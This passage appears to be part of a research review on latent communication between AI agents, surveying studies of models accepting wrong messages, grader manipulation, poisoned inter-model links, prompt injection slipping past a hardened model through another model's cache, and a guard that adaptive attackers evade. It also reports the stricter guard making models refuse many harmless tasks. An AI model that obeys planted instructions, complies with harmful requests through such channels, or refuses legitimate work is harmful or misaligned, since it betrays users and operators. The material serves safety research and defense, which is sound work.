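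Few simple remedies worked. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect it, and general warnings helped only slightly. Pointing out exactly where the message contradicted the evidence helped more, but that requires someone to have found the error already. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference against natural mistakes on HotpotQA for three of four models. GPT-5.4's switching rate rose from 15 to 32 percent, though that could be chance. The same reasoning lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's switching rate from 45 to 9 percent when researchers had inserted the errors. Tests that use only artificial errors may therefore make a filter look better than it is.

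### Stubbornness and judgment

A model that never changes its answer resists wrong messages, but it also rejects corrections. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) distinguished this from good judgment by having simulated users challenge seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. The user pushed for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The messages gave no argument, so the model could judge them only by checking the question again or by relying on the user's claims about expertise or sources.

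They measured discrimination with *d*′, a statistic from signal detection theory. In terms of correction and preservation rates,

*d*′ = *z*(correction rate) − *z*(1 − preservation rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means that the model gives in equally often to right and wrong users. The filter in the payoff example, which accepts 90 percent of true messages and 30 percent of false ones, has a *d*′ of 1.8.

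| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53 to 81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 to 97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 to 100% | too close to 100% to estimate |

The two GPT-6 models, the newest in any of these experiments, were selective about which of the user's answers they accepted. The other five corrected at least 79 percent of their errors when the user was right, but they would have accepted most wrong answers too. Some of the measured discrimination between right and wrong answers may come from differences between the questions, since a model may abandon its own answer more readily when that answer is wrong, whoever asks it to.

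Basta and colleagues also tested instructing models to change an answer only if a fresh check or a verifiable fact supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction raised Llama's preservation rate from 3 to 89 percent but lowered its correction rate from 99 to 38 percent. It made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answers but no better at judging when to change them.

### Labels that say who is speaking

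In text, a system can state the source next to the message. This worked well when Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. The rule specified which source to trust, so users couldn't satisfy it by insisting. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made or claimed to make a change without valid verification in 960 conversations each. They also carried out at least 98 percent of verified requests. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule, mostly when users claimed authority.

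Labels without such a rule have less predictable effects. Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong message as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or without a label, and found no detectable difference on HotpotQA. Adding an instruction that the evidence took precedence didn't help either, since GPT-4o-mini switched answers on 16 of 64 questions with the instruction and 17 without it.

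Other labels do change what models accept, but not always for good reasons. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants all supported. The models adopted it 13.3 percent of the time. Once assigned to a "blue" group, they adopted it 16.4 percent of the time if the others were blue and 4.2 percent if they were green. The colors had no meaning, so the lower rate does not show better judgment. A model that rejects false answers because they come from green participants would presumably reject true answers from them too.

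Without group labels, reasoning before answering halved the rate to 6.7 percent. Reasoning also removed most of the group effects. But it had poor results in Gong and colleagues' test, possibly because the senders there gave a plausible argument along with a natural mistake, whereas the participants in Soffer and colleagues' test supported an answer that the experimenters had chosen.

Labels may also matter less than repetition. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the speakers from such prompts and left only the repeated wrong answer, and most of the effect remained. Attributing the answer to a panel of experts increased the effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) likewise found that an expert label influenced models more than the structure of the group did. Any sender can claim to be an expert, so a label protects the receiver only if the system supplies it rather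 than the sender.

### Separating instructions from data

In text systems, developers also try to separate what a model should obey from what it should only read. They train models to rank messages by role, usually with the system's instructions first, then the user's, then text returned by tools such as a web browser. Wording alone doesn't determine whether a model should treat text as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be data in one context and contain a command in another.

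Models follow this ranking imperfectly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, they followed the system's instructions over the user's in 84.6 percent of cases, but followed the user's instructions over text from tools in only 69.6 percent. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent.

A designer might therefore expect that putting untrusted text in the lowest-ranked role would protect a receiver. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this defense with models that grade answers to math problems. An automated attacker searched for text that would make the grader accept a submission containing no solution.

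| Layout of the grader's prompt | Attacks that fooled GPT-5.4 | Attacks that fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system role, answer in the user role | 43% | 66% |
| Same, with a warning not to trust the answer | 2% | 36% |
| Answer in the tool role | 60% | 91% |
| Answer in the tool role, with warnings | 63% | 28% |

Moving the answer to the tool role made both graders easier to fool, except when Sonnet received a warning. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tools as sources of truth. A plain warning made GPT-5.4 harder to fool, and its effect was far larger than that of the role. But on a task where graders scored answers from 1 to 10, the same warning did not make most models harder to fool.

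### Having a second model read the message

A model from any company can read a text message before the receiver does. To read a latent message, that model would need a link, or someone would have to turn the message back into words. The system in *Under the Influence* has the same limit because it must first extract a recommended action from the advice.

Gong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare GPT-4o-mini's messages with the evidence and flag those that were probably wrong. When a message was flagged, the receiver, another copy of GPT-4o-mini, answered the question without it.

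| Questions | Sender wrong | Messages flagged | Flagged correctly | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 92 of 150 | 61 | 56 | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 70 of 160 | 37 | 30 | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 16 of 120 | 20 | 7 | 74.2% → 73.0% |

The checker missed between 39 and 57 percent of the wrong messages. It still helped with database queries, where most messages were wrong, but was slightly harmful on 2WikiMultihopQA, where 87 percent of messages were right and most of its flags were false alarms. Gong and colleagues estimate that removing flagged messages helps on database queries if at least 66 percent of the flags are correct, and on 2WikiMultihopQA if at least 94 percent are. This matches the payoff example, in which a filter stops being worthwhile once nearly all messages are true.

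Replacing the receiver as well gave the best results. When a model from another family answered the flagged database questions without the message, the score rose to 49.3 percent. Part of that gain comes from using a more capable model. Attackers can also target the second reader, as the attacks on GPT-5.4 show.

### Asking for reasons

An agent that receives a message in words can ask the sender why it should believe a claim, but this helps only if it checks the answer. In Basta and colleagues' test, five of the seven models were more likely to give in when the user named a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Naming a textbook also made DeepSeek-V3.2 and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognized the real ones could have done better.

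Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested reasons that a model could check from the message itself. In one example, four sources in a workplace chat disagreed about what share of its customers a company keeps. Three put it at around 82 percent. The fourth said 49 percent and described a sensible method, but its 95 percent confidence interval was impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400. It was 0.06 percentage points wide and should have been about 4.

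When the researchers showed the models such a claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified this flaw at least 95 percent of the time. They rarely used that ability in the group chat. Across three subjects, adding impossible statistics to a sound method increased a source's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source significant weight.

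Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that it made the models more skeptical in general instead of more discerning, but their numbers suggest that some models did become more selective. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source with the statistics), GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus 4.5 also became more selective, but three other models did not lower their trust in the impossible statistics appreciably, and two of those raised it. The improvements depended on a checklist that named the error in advance, which a designer could rarely do.

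## Experiments on whether a receiver can reject a bad latent message

Models reject only some of the bad messages they get in words, and they might do better or worse with latent ones. Researchers have tested this with wrong answers from an honest sender, harmful requests and planted instructions. Some experiments used copies of one model, and others connected different models through a link, which can itself cause failures.

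### Wrong answers from a copy of the same model

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the one needed to assess the argument against latent messages. Three copies of Qwen3-4B each answered a question alone, and the researchers stored their reasoning and answers. The researchers then ran all six sender-receiver pairings of the copies. The receiver got the question, its own earlier reasoning and answer, and one message from the sender. The prompt told it to revise its answer only if it found a concrete error in its reasoning or better evidence. Neither copy was told which answer was right.

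The correction and preservation rates come from the pairs in which exactly one model was right at first, so that a right sender could correct a wrong receiver or a wrong sender could mislead a right one. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, there were 116 pairs of each kind. The table gives both rates in percent, with the correction rate first. (ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level ones.)

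| Message | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 98 | 8 / 93 | 13 / 92 | 14 / 96 |
| Final answer only | 39 / 80 | 39 / 63 | 39 / 71 | 56 / 63 |
| Full text | 80 / 42 | 81 / 35 | 51 / 52 | 75 / 47 |
| StateBridge | 54 / 72 | 69 / 45 | 39 / 74 | 64 / 52 |
| LatentMAS | 70 / 33 | 58 / 46 | 60 / 47 | 61 / 51 |

Even when they received the sender's full text, these receivers abandoned more than half of their right answers on MedQA when the sender was wrong. Gong and colleagues found preservation rates of 73 to 96 percent, but their receivers were larger models and had documents to check, while these receivers could only compare the sender's reasoning with their own.

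Overall accuracy doesn't reflect these differences. Li and colleagues estimate that accuracy on the full GSM8K test was between 94.7 and 94.8 percent with full text, with StateBridge and with LatentMAS, although preservation ranged from 47 to 74 percent. Most GSM8K questions were easy enough for all three copies to answer on their own, so few revisions affected overall accuracy.

The receivers seem to have used the latent messages. Across all 720 MedQA pairs, including those in which both models started right or both wrong, receivers of StateBridge messages switched to the sender's answer 128 times and to some other answer 4 times. For LatentMAS the counts were 207 and 10, and with no message they were 11 and 16. If the messages had only disrupted the receivers, more of the new answers would have been ones that neither model had given. Cheng and colleagues would still want a control with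 messages taken from other questions before attributing the changes to the messages' content, and Li and colleagues didn't run one.

### Preservation at equal correction rates

A fair comparison of the messages has to hold one of the two rates equal. Li and colleagues do this for the answer-only messages by working out what would happen if a system sent full text at random some of the time and nothing otherwise. The same calculation works for latent messages. On MedQA, sending full text 65 percent of the time would match StateBridge's correction rate:

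correction: 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 7 ≈ 54 percent

preservation: 0.65 × 42 + 0.35 × 98 ≈ 62 percent

StateBridge's actual preservation rate was 72 percent, about 10 points higher. The next table repeats this calculation for every test, including those Li and colleagues ran with Qwen3-8B. A positive number means that receivers kept more right answers with the latent message than with text at the same correction rate.

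| Test | StateBridge | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 4B | +10 | −17 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | +1 | −7 |
| GSM8K, 4B | +9 | no match possible |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4B | −4 | −7 |
| MedQA, 8B | +18 | −8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | −2 | +1 |

On GSM8K, LatentMAS corrected more errors than full text did, so no mixture of full text and no message can match it. Each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the largest differences mean much.

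The argument against latent messages predicts that the numbers should all be negative. LatentMAS's results mostly fit this prediction, but StateBridge's don't. The results do fit the narrower prediction that the loss should be smallest when a message enters where words would and passes through every layer. StateBridge's vectors do this, while LatentMAS puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's prompt. On a small set of programming problems, receivers also kept 27 of 28 right answers with StateBridge, 26 with full text and only 17 with LatentMAS.

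However, these messages differ in content as well as form. Full text is the response the sender wrote after it finished reasoning. StateBridge normally sends states from the last 64 positions of that response, which probably contain the conclusion but little of the argument. LatentMAS sends the cache for everything, including the sender's prompt and the reasoning it did before writing its response. Content has a large effect by itself, since adding the sender's reasoning to the bare answer raised correction by 12 to 42 points and lowered preservation by 16 to 38. LatentMAS may have lower preservation because a long argument for a wrong answer persuades the receiver, and StateBridge may do well because it sends little of the argument.

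A better test would send the last 64 tokens once as words and once as StateBridge vectors, or give one receiver the sender's whole reasoning as text and another the sender's cache. Without such a comparison, the study neither confirms nor refutes a general loss of vigilance. Results from one channel design may also not apply to another. Cheng and colleagues applied their swapping test to three latent channels, including C2C, and detected a different level of content transfer in each.

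### Telling the receiver to verify

Li and colleagues also repeated the MedQA and GPQA-Diamond tests on the 4B model with a stricter procedure. The receiver had to check each claim in the message against the facts in the problem, do the same for its own earlier reasoning, and then give the answer supported by the claims that passed.

| Message | MedQA before → after | GPQA-Diamond before → after |
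|---|---|---|
| Full text | 80 / 42 → 57 / 67 | 75 / 47 → 55 / 61 |
| StateBridge | 54 / 72 → 28 / 85 | 64 / 52 → 51 / 70 |
| LatentMAS | 70 / 33 → 44 / 78 | 61 / 51 → 44 / 75 |

The procedure made receivers less likely to change their answers with every kind of message. It clearly made them more selective only with LatentMAS on MedQA, where preservation rose by 46 points and correction fell by 26. With StateBridge on MedQA, correction fell by more than preservation rose. On GPQA-Diamond, the two changes were too similar in size to tell whether receivers had become more selective.

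At equal correction rates, LatentMAS went from 17 points behind to 3 points ahead on MedQA, and from 7 points behind to 5 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond. Both leads are well within the margin of error, but the large disadvantage was gone. If a latent message always bypassed the receiver's judgment, a written instruction shouldn't have been able to remove that disadvantage.

Another possible explanation is that some receivers treated the message as missing. The prompt referred to an external message, but LatentMAS delivered its cache elsewhere, so the place for the message was blank. Under the stricter procedure, receivers were supposed to move on to their own reasoning if they had no external message. They can't all have ignored the cache, because the correction rate on MedQA was still 44 percent, compared with 3 percent when there was no message.

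### A specialist that lies

The senders in that study were mistaken but honest. *When Latent Agents Lie* tested a dishonest sender, again using copies of Qwen3-4B and therefore no link. A coordinator combined contributions from several specialists, one of which was told to support a particular wrong answer.

On 65 questions, the coordinator that received caches gave 21 right answers with honest specialists and 15 with the liar, whose answer it chose 27 times. The coordinator that received short written statements improved with the liar, from 15 right answers to 21. There is no obvious reason a liar would help, so a difference of six questions is probably mostly noise. The fall from 21 to 15 could also be chance (*p* = 0.15). The results weakly suggest that caches gave the liar more influence, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

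### Harmful requests and links trained on mathematics

Training a link between different models can change how a team responds to harmful requests. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* compared teams that used words with the same teams connected by links. The researchers trained the links on 1,904 harmless mathematics examples and left the models unchanged. They then measured compliance with 1,133 harmful requests from four public sets. Three of the scores are the percentage of requests carried out, and the fourth measures how much help the response gave.

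The main experiment trained each link to make the receiver reproduce reference answers token by token. Another experiment started from the same untrained links but used only mathematics and rewarded the system for the quality of its complete responses.

| Layout | Words | Links trained on reference answers | Links trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
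| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

When the links were trained on reference answers, mean harmful compliance rose in all three layouts. Accuracy on competition mathematics also rose from 51.5 to 65.3 percent in the first layout and from 58.3 to 59.5 percent in the second, and all three systems ran faster. A developer who measured only accuracy and speed would have thought the first two were improvements.

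Every agent in these teams also read the user's harmful request in words, so the receiver saw the same request whichever way the agents communicated. The latent message changed how the receiver responded to that request, which is a different failure from believing a false claim.

In the two-agent layout, the change happened mainly at the first word. The probability that the response would begin with a refusal was 82 percent when the receiver worked alone, 84 percent after a message in words, and 29 percent with the trained link. The model could still refuse once it had started to. Forcing its first word to be "Sorry" lowered harmful compliance from 31.1 to 1.6. Forcing "No" lowered it to 3.7, even "I" lowered it to 9.6, and a five-token refusal at the start lowered it to zero.

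This fits earlier research that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with an apology, for example, usually continues as a refusal. The mathematics examples always rewarded the receiver for doing the task, never for refusing. The researchers suggest that the link learned to produce inputs that push the receiver toward answering.

Two controls help separate the effect of the latent form from the effect of training the link. With an untrained link, the receiver started with a refusal 94 percent of the time, and its harmful compliance was 8.5, compared with 9.0 when it worked alone, so unfamiliar vectors in the input didn't weaken refusals by themselves. But an untrained link presumably transmits little that the receiver can use, so this control doesn't show that a useful latent message would be harmless.

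The links trained by reward are more informative because they did transmit something useful. They were more accurate in mathematics than the other links in every layout, and harmful compliance was lower. In the two-agent layout, reward training removed about 87 percent of the increase in harmful compliance over words. With two experts and a summarizer, the reward-trained links were safer than words, but in the chain of three, harmful compliance was still six times as high as with words. The choice of training therefore explains most of the original increase in the first two layouts, but less than half of it in the chain.

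Making about 10 percent of the training examples harmful raised average harmful compliance across the layouts from 27.9 with clean links to 58.2. An attacker with complete control of the training could raise the average to 76.9. In the layout with a summarizer, harmful compliance reached 95.9 under this attack. Accuracy on mathematics and GPQA-Diamond was higher there than with clean links, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the attack.

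### Repairing the links

The same researchers then tried to repair the links without changing any model. They trained the links further, penalizing harmful compliance and rewarding correct math answers. Across nine compromised systems, mean harmful compliance fell from 70.3 to 4.8. Every repaired system complied less than the same layout had with its original, untampered links.

Mathematics accuracy averaged 67.4 percent after repair, about the same as with clean links, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 33.6 percent, compared with 36.4 percent with clean links. The repair did the most harm in the three systems whose abilities the attack had preserved, lowering their mathematics accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

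The reported results probably make the repair look somewhat better than it is. Its training used harmful requests from AdvBench, which was also one of the four test sets. Scores on the other three also fell in every case, so the improvement isn't just memorization. But the usefulness tests covered only mathematics and science, not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the improvement may come with a tendency to refuse requests the systems should fulfill.

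The repair supports the view that designers can fix some of these problems with training, but it doesn't teach the receiver to judge messages. The receiver is unchanged and still depends on the link for inputs that lead it to refuse, so whoever trains the link next can undo the repair.

### When another model reads the request

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which the sender processes the entire prompt and a link translates its cache for the receiver. The receiver processes only the last token of the prompt before it starts to answer, so it doesn't read the request itself. This is meant to save time when a conversation moves from one model to another, for example when a small model passes a hard question to a larger one.

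They tested three such pairs: Qwen3-14B to 32B, Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, and Ministral-3-8B to 14B. Each pair used four kinds of link, and each link was fitted once on web text and once on chat conversations, for 24 combinations. In 13 of the 24, compliance with 240 undisguised harmful requests was significantly higher than when the receiver read the requests directly, by up to 24.6 percentage points. In seven of those 13, it was also significantly higher than the sender's own rate, so a more compliant sender can't fully explain the increase.

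Four of the eight Llama combinations significantly reduced the receiver's harmful compliance, by up to 15.8 points, without noticeably increasing refusals of safe requests. Only two of these reductions persisted when the researchers let the model sample its answers instead of always taking the most probable token. Links between different model families also had mixed effects, with four of six raising harmful compliance, one by 32.9 points.

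Every link lowered the receiver's accuracy on MMLU, by 3 to 14 points, but the links that lowered it more didn't raise harmful compliance more, so poor translation in general doesn't explain the increases. A link can preserve most of the information needed for school subjects and still distort whatever leads a model to refuse, because the people who fit these links optimize for accuracy and don't test for refusals.

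The sender had a larger and more consistent effect. Baser and colleagues replaced it with a public version of the same model altered to stop refusing, and left the receiver and link unchanged. Harmful compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16 to 45 points. The receiver's general abilities stayed about the same, so routine ability tests would miss the change. With deliberately manipulative requests, the largest increase through an ordinary sender was 69.2 points. Attackers who knew the internals of both models and the link succeeded on 92.5 percent of requests in one Llama combination, compared with 37.5 percent when they attacked the receiver directly.

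### Planted instructions

A user might ask a coding assistant to fix a bug described on a web page. The main agent is trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, but it delegates reading the page to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model returns a translated cache, the main agent writes the fix without processing the page itself.

Baser and colleagues tested this arrangement with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a hardened version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompts have a separate role for untrusted data, and its developers trained it to ignore any instructions there. The researchers took 208 tasks that each came with a document and planted a harmless instruction in the document to print a certain word. They tested eight variants of this instruction.

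| Which model reads the task and document | Which model answers | Link | Planted instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened 8B | Hardened 8B | none | 0.4% |
| Ordinary 8B | Ordinary 8B | none | 34.7% |
| Ordinary 8B | Hardened 8B | none | 31.9% |
| Ordinary 3B | Hardened 8B | four links fitted on web text | 26.2 to 29.7% |
| Ordinary 3B | Hardened 8B | four links fitted on chat text | 1.9 to 44.2% |

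The 1.9 percent figure doesn't mean that the hardened model resisted, because with that link it refused the user's whole request on about half or more of the prompts in one type of attack. On a second set of 3,000 questions, each with a more elaborate planted task, the hardened model carried out 2.1 percent of those tasks when it read the text itself and 6.7 to 20.1 percent through the links.

In the third row of the table, the ordinary 8B model read the text and the hardened 8B model answered using the ordinary model's cache. The two models are so similar that the cache needed no translation, so translation errors can't explain the result. The hardened model still followed nearly as many planted instructions as the ordinary one. Its scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to normal, so the cache hadn't damaged its other abilities. The special training must act mainly while the model is reading,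 by changing the keys and values it computes for untrusted text. Most of that protection is lost when another model computes them.

Labels didn't solve the problem either. The ordinary model's prompt had the same separate role for untrusted data, but that model had never learned what the role meant. This is good evidence that a warning protects a receiver best when it can influence how the receiver processes each word of a message. Here the label came before the document, but it could affect only the sender's computation.

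The same reasoning implies that a cache from another copy of the hardened model would be safe from this failure. The copy would compute the same keys and values as the receiver, so the receiver should follow 0.4 percent of the planted instructions, as it does when it reads the document itself. The weakness comes from letting a less protected model read the document, which is easy to overlook with latent messages because the answer still comes from the hardened model.

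The jump from 0.4 to 44.2 percent, however, compares a model that reads the document itself with one that relies on another model's reading, not latent messages with words. In a team that used words, the 3B model would write a summary. It followed 42.7 percent of the planted instructions when it answered alone, so some of its summaries would presumably contain the attacker's text or leave out what the user asked for. The hardened model would at least process the summary itself and might ignore an instruction in it. Baser and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so it is still unknown how much riskier a cache is than a written summary.

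They also did not test a receiver that reads the user's task itself and gets only the document as a cache, because none of the published links can attach a translated piece to the receiver's existing cache. They expect that this setup wouldn't restore the protection, because the hardened model still wouldn't read the document.

### A guard for translated caches

Baser and colleagues also built a defense called HandoffGuard, a small network that adjusts a translated cache before the receiver uses it. They trained it on caches from both an ordinary sender and one altered to stop refusing. Training aimed to make the first 32 tokens of the receiver's answer match what it would have written after reading the prompt itself. The guard is therefore trained to restore the receiver's normal behavior rather than to make it refuse. For a stricter version, they added deliberately disturbed inputs to the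 training.

The table shows harmful compliance when the sender was the altered model.

| Receiver | Reads the request itself | No guard | Standard guard | Stricter guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The standard guard brought harmful compliance close to normal. The receivers lost at most 1.8 points on MMLU compared with unguarded transfer, and refused about as many safe requests as they do when they read the prompt themselves. The guard adds less than a tenth of the time the receiver would need to process a long prompt, so most of the time saved by sending a cache remains. The stricter version makes some models refuse too many harmless requests. Llama refused 87 percent of those that involved role-play.

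The guard was a much less satisfactory fix for planted instructions, because it worked largely by making the model refuse. With one of the links fitted on web text, the hardened model followed 29.6 percent of planted instructions without the guard, 10.0 percent with the standard version, and none with the stricter version. With the standard version, the model refused 24 percent of the tasks whose documents contained a planted instruction. With the stricter version, it refused 94 percent of those tasks and 18 percent of tasks with clean documents. When the hardened model reads the document itself, it can ignore the planted instruction and still do what the user asked. With the stricter guard, an attacker can stop the work just by planting an instruction. Baser and colleagues trained the guard on harmful requests, not planted instructions, and think it may have treated the planted instructions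 as harmful requests.

The guard also depends on conditions like those it trained under. Its tests used the same altered senders as its training, so they don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. With a different kind of link between the Qwen models, the stricter guard lowered harmful compliance only from 55.0 to 33.8 percent. Retraining it for that link lowered the figure to 19.6 percent. Attackers who knew how the guard worked and adapted the sender to it got past the stricter version on 73 to 88 percent of requests.

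In those last attacks, the receiver complied even though an internal signal that normally accompanies refusal was as strong as when it read a harmful request directly. That signal had been weak with the unadapted sender and no guard. A model can apparently detect that a request is harmful and still carry it out, much as the models in *Under the Influence* followed advice they had rated as harmful. A defense that only restores the receiver's recognition of harm would not stop such an attack. Baser and colleagues recommend that operators keep the guard's parameters private and verify where each cache came from.

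## Experiments on how errors travel through latent messages

When agents pass on a bad message, the error can fade, grow or reach the last agent unchanged. The error may be a falsehood, a wrong claim that arrives intact, for example that the highest point in Texas is 20,310 feet. It may also be a distortion, a change to the message itself, as when an imperfect link blurs a correct height. Words and latent messages differ most in how distortion affects them.

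### Rounding removes small errors

Writing a message in words loses information at every handoff, as supporters of latent messages stress, but it also removes small disturbances. A slightly altered activation usually leads to the same most probable token, so the next agent starts from the same embedding it would have received without the disturbance.

Suppose a signal of 0 or 1 passes through ten steps, and each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At the end, the receiver takes anything above 0.5 as a 1. If every agent passes on exactly the number it received, the disturbances partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of

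0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32

The receiver then misreads the signal about 6 percent of the time. If every agent instead rounds the number to 0 or 1 before passing it on, the signal changes only when a single disturbance exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations. Over ten steps, that happens about 3 times in a million.

Rounding stops helping when the noise is large compared with the gap between the two values.

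| Noise added at each step | Misread after ten steps, unrounded | Misread after ten steps, rounded each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 49% |

With noise of 0.5, agents round to the wrong value so often that the receiver is only about as accurate as guessing. Unrounded numbers do better at this noise level, because a value of 0.6 still shows that the original might have been 0.

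A system can also round partway, as StateBridge does when it moves its vectors toward token embeddings. With noise of 0.1, moving the signal the same 30 percent of the way toward 0 or 1 at each step would reduce misreadings from about 6 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

Noise also limits how many different signals are worth having. Nowak and Krakauer (1999), in *The Evolution of Language*, studied this limit for speech sounds. In a simple version of their model, a speaker has *n* sounds, each of which stands for one thing, and any two sounds resemble each other to a degree *e*, between 0 and 1. The average number of things the speaker can get across is

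*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*)

With *e* at 0.1, speakers can convey about 5.3 things using 10 sounds and about 9.2 using 100, but never more than 10, however many sounds they use. Nowak and Krakauer call this an error limit and show that speakers can overcome it by combining sounds into words. With two-sound words built from the same 10 sounds, they can convey about 28 things. By the same reasoning, an activation that can hold 65,536 bits conveys far fewer if a link blurs nearby values, while a long sequence of clearly distinct tokens can convey a lot.

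Rounding does not correct a false statement. If ten agents copy "Texas, 20,310 feet" without error, the last one still gets the wrong height.

Some latent messages add no noise. Computers copy numbers exactly, so handing a KV cache to another copy of the same model leaves it unchanged. A system adds distortion when it approximates, such as by feeding an activation back in as if it were an embedding, translating a state for a different model, or compressing a cache. Based on the example, we should therefore expect problems in long stretches of wordless reasoning and in chains of links, but not when one model passes an exact copy of its cache to another copy of itself.

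Some evidence that occasional rounding helps comes from reasoning inside a single model. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write out the most important fifth of the tokens in each reasoning step and replace the rest with activations. With Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy on mathematics was 5.1 percent higher (relative) than with earlier methods that wrote nothing, at similar reasoning lengths. Writing out important tokens also worked better than writing out random ones. But the written tokens gave the model extra training targets, so the gain may not come from removing noise.

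### Longer reasoning without words

*LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distortion builds up in LatentMAS, where three agents reason without words for a set number of steps before a fourth answers. If each step adds distortion that later steps carry forward, more steps should lower accuracy.

They first measured how much the wordless reasoning contributes. In their main control, the first three agents processed their prompts and passed on their caches without any further reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in percent across seven benchmarks.

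| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 77.1 | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Team, caches of prompts only | 79.2 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Team, with 20 wordless steps per agent | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.9 |
| Team, messages in words | 80.6 | 83.0 | 85.7 |

Handing over the prompts' caches helped a little, and adding wordless reasoning more than canceled the benefit. They then varied the number of steps.

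| Wordless steps per agent | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no conversion | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 81.9 | not tested |
| 10 | 74.3 | 65.4 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 81.5 | 56.9 |
| 40 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 81.5 | 28.2 |
| 80 | 64.3 | 63.5 | 81.3 | 7.2 |

LatentMAS converts each activation with the table *W*ₐ before feeding it back in. Qwen3-4B uses the same table to read tokens and to choose them, so the conversion hardly changes anything. Qwen3-8B uses two separate tables, and *W*ₐ reproduces the embeddings with a relative error of 92 percent. Without *W*ₐ, the 8B model's accuracy stayed flat up to 80 steps. Most of its accuracy loss therefore came from the poor conversion, and nearly all of that loss occurred within ten steps.

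The 4B model's gradual decline looks more like accumulating noise, because its conversion is nearly exact and removing the conversion made little difference. Its accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per step up to the tenth step, and by about 0.14 points per step from the twentieth to the eightieth. The harm adds up, but it doesn't appear to accelerate in these scores. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the distortion at each step, so it is still a hypothesis that later steps amplify earlier errors.

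The 14B model's collapse is a different kind of failure, in which the distortion is severe enough to disrupt the receiver without steering it toward any particular conclusion. After 80 steps per agent, the model scored 5.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so the final agent must usually have failed to give a usable answer.

In one control, replacing the wordless steps with zeros left both smaller models close to the prompts-only score, so extra positions in the cache do no harm by themselves. In another, random vectors with the magnitude of ordinary embeddings lowered the 4B model to 43.2 percent but left the 8B model at 81.4 percent. The 8B model was apparently robust to pure noise, but not to the badly converted activations.

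Yang and colleagues also tested how much information about a question the reasoning steps preserve. They trained a simple classifier to name the specific field of a GPQA question, such as organic chemistry or astrophysics, from an agent's activations. A perfect score is 100, and an uninformed classifier gets about 6. The classifier scored 47.1 from the 8B planner's first wordless state and 22.6 from the first 20 together. When the planner wrote its plan in words, the score rose from 43.7 to 62.1. A written plan often repeats the subject of a question, which would make the classifier's job easier, but the wordless states still evidently didn't build up information in the same way. The final agent has its own copy of the question, so it doesn't depend on the wordless states to identify the subject.

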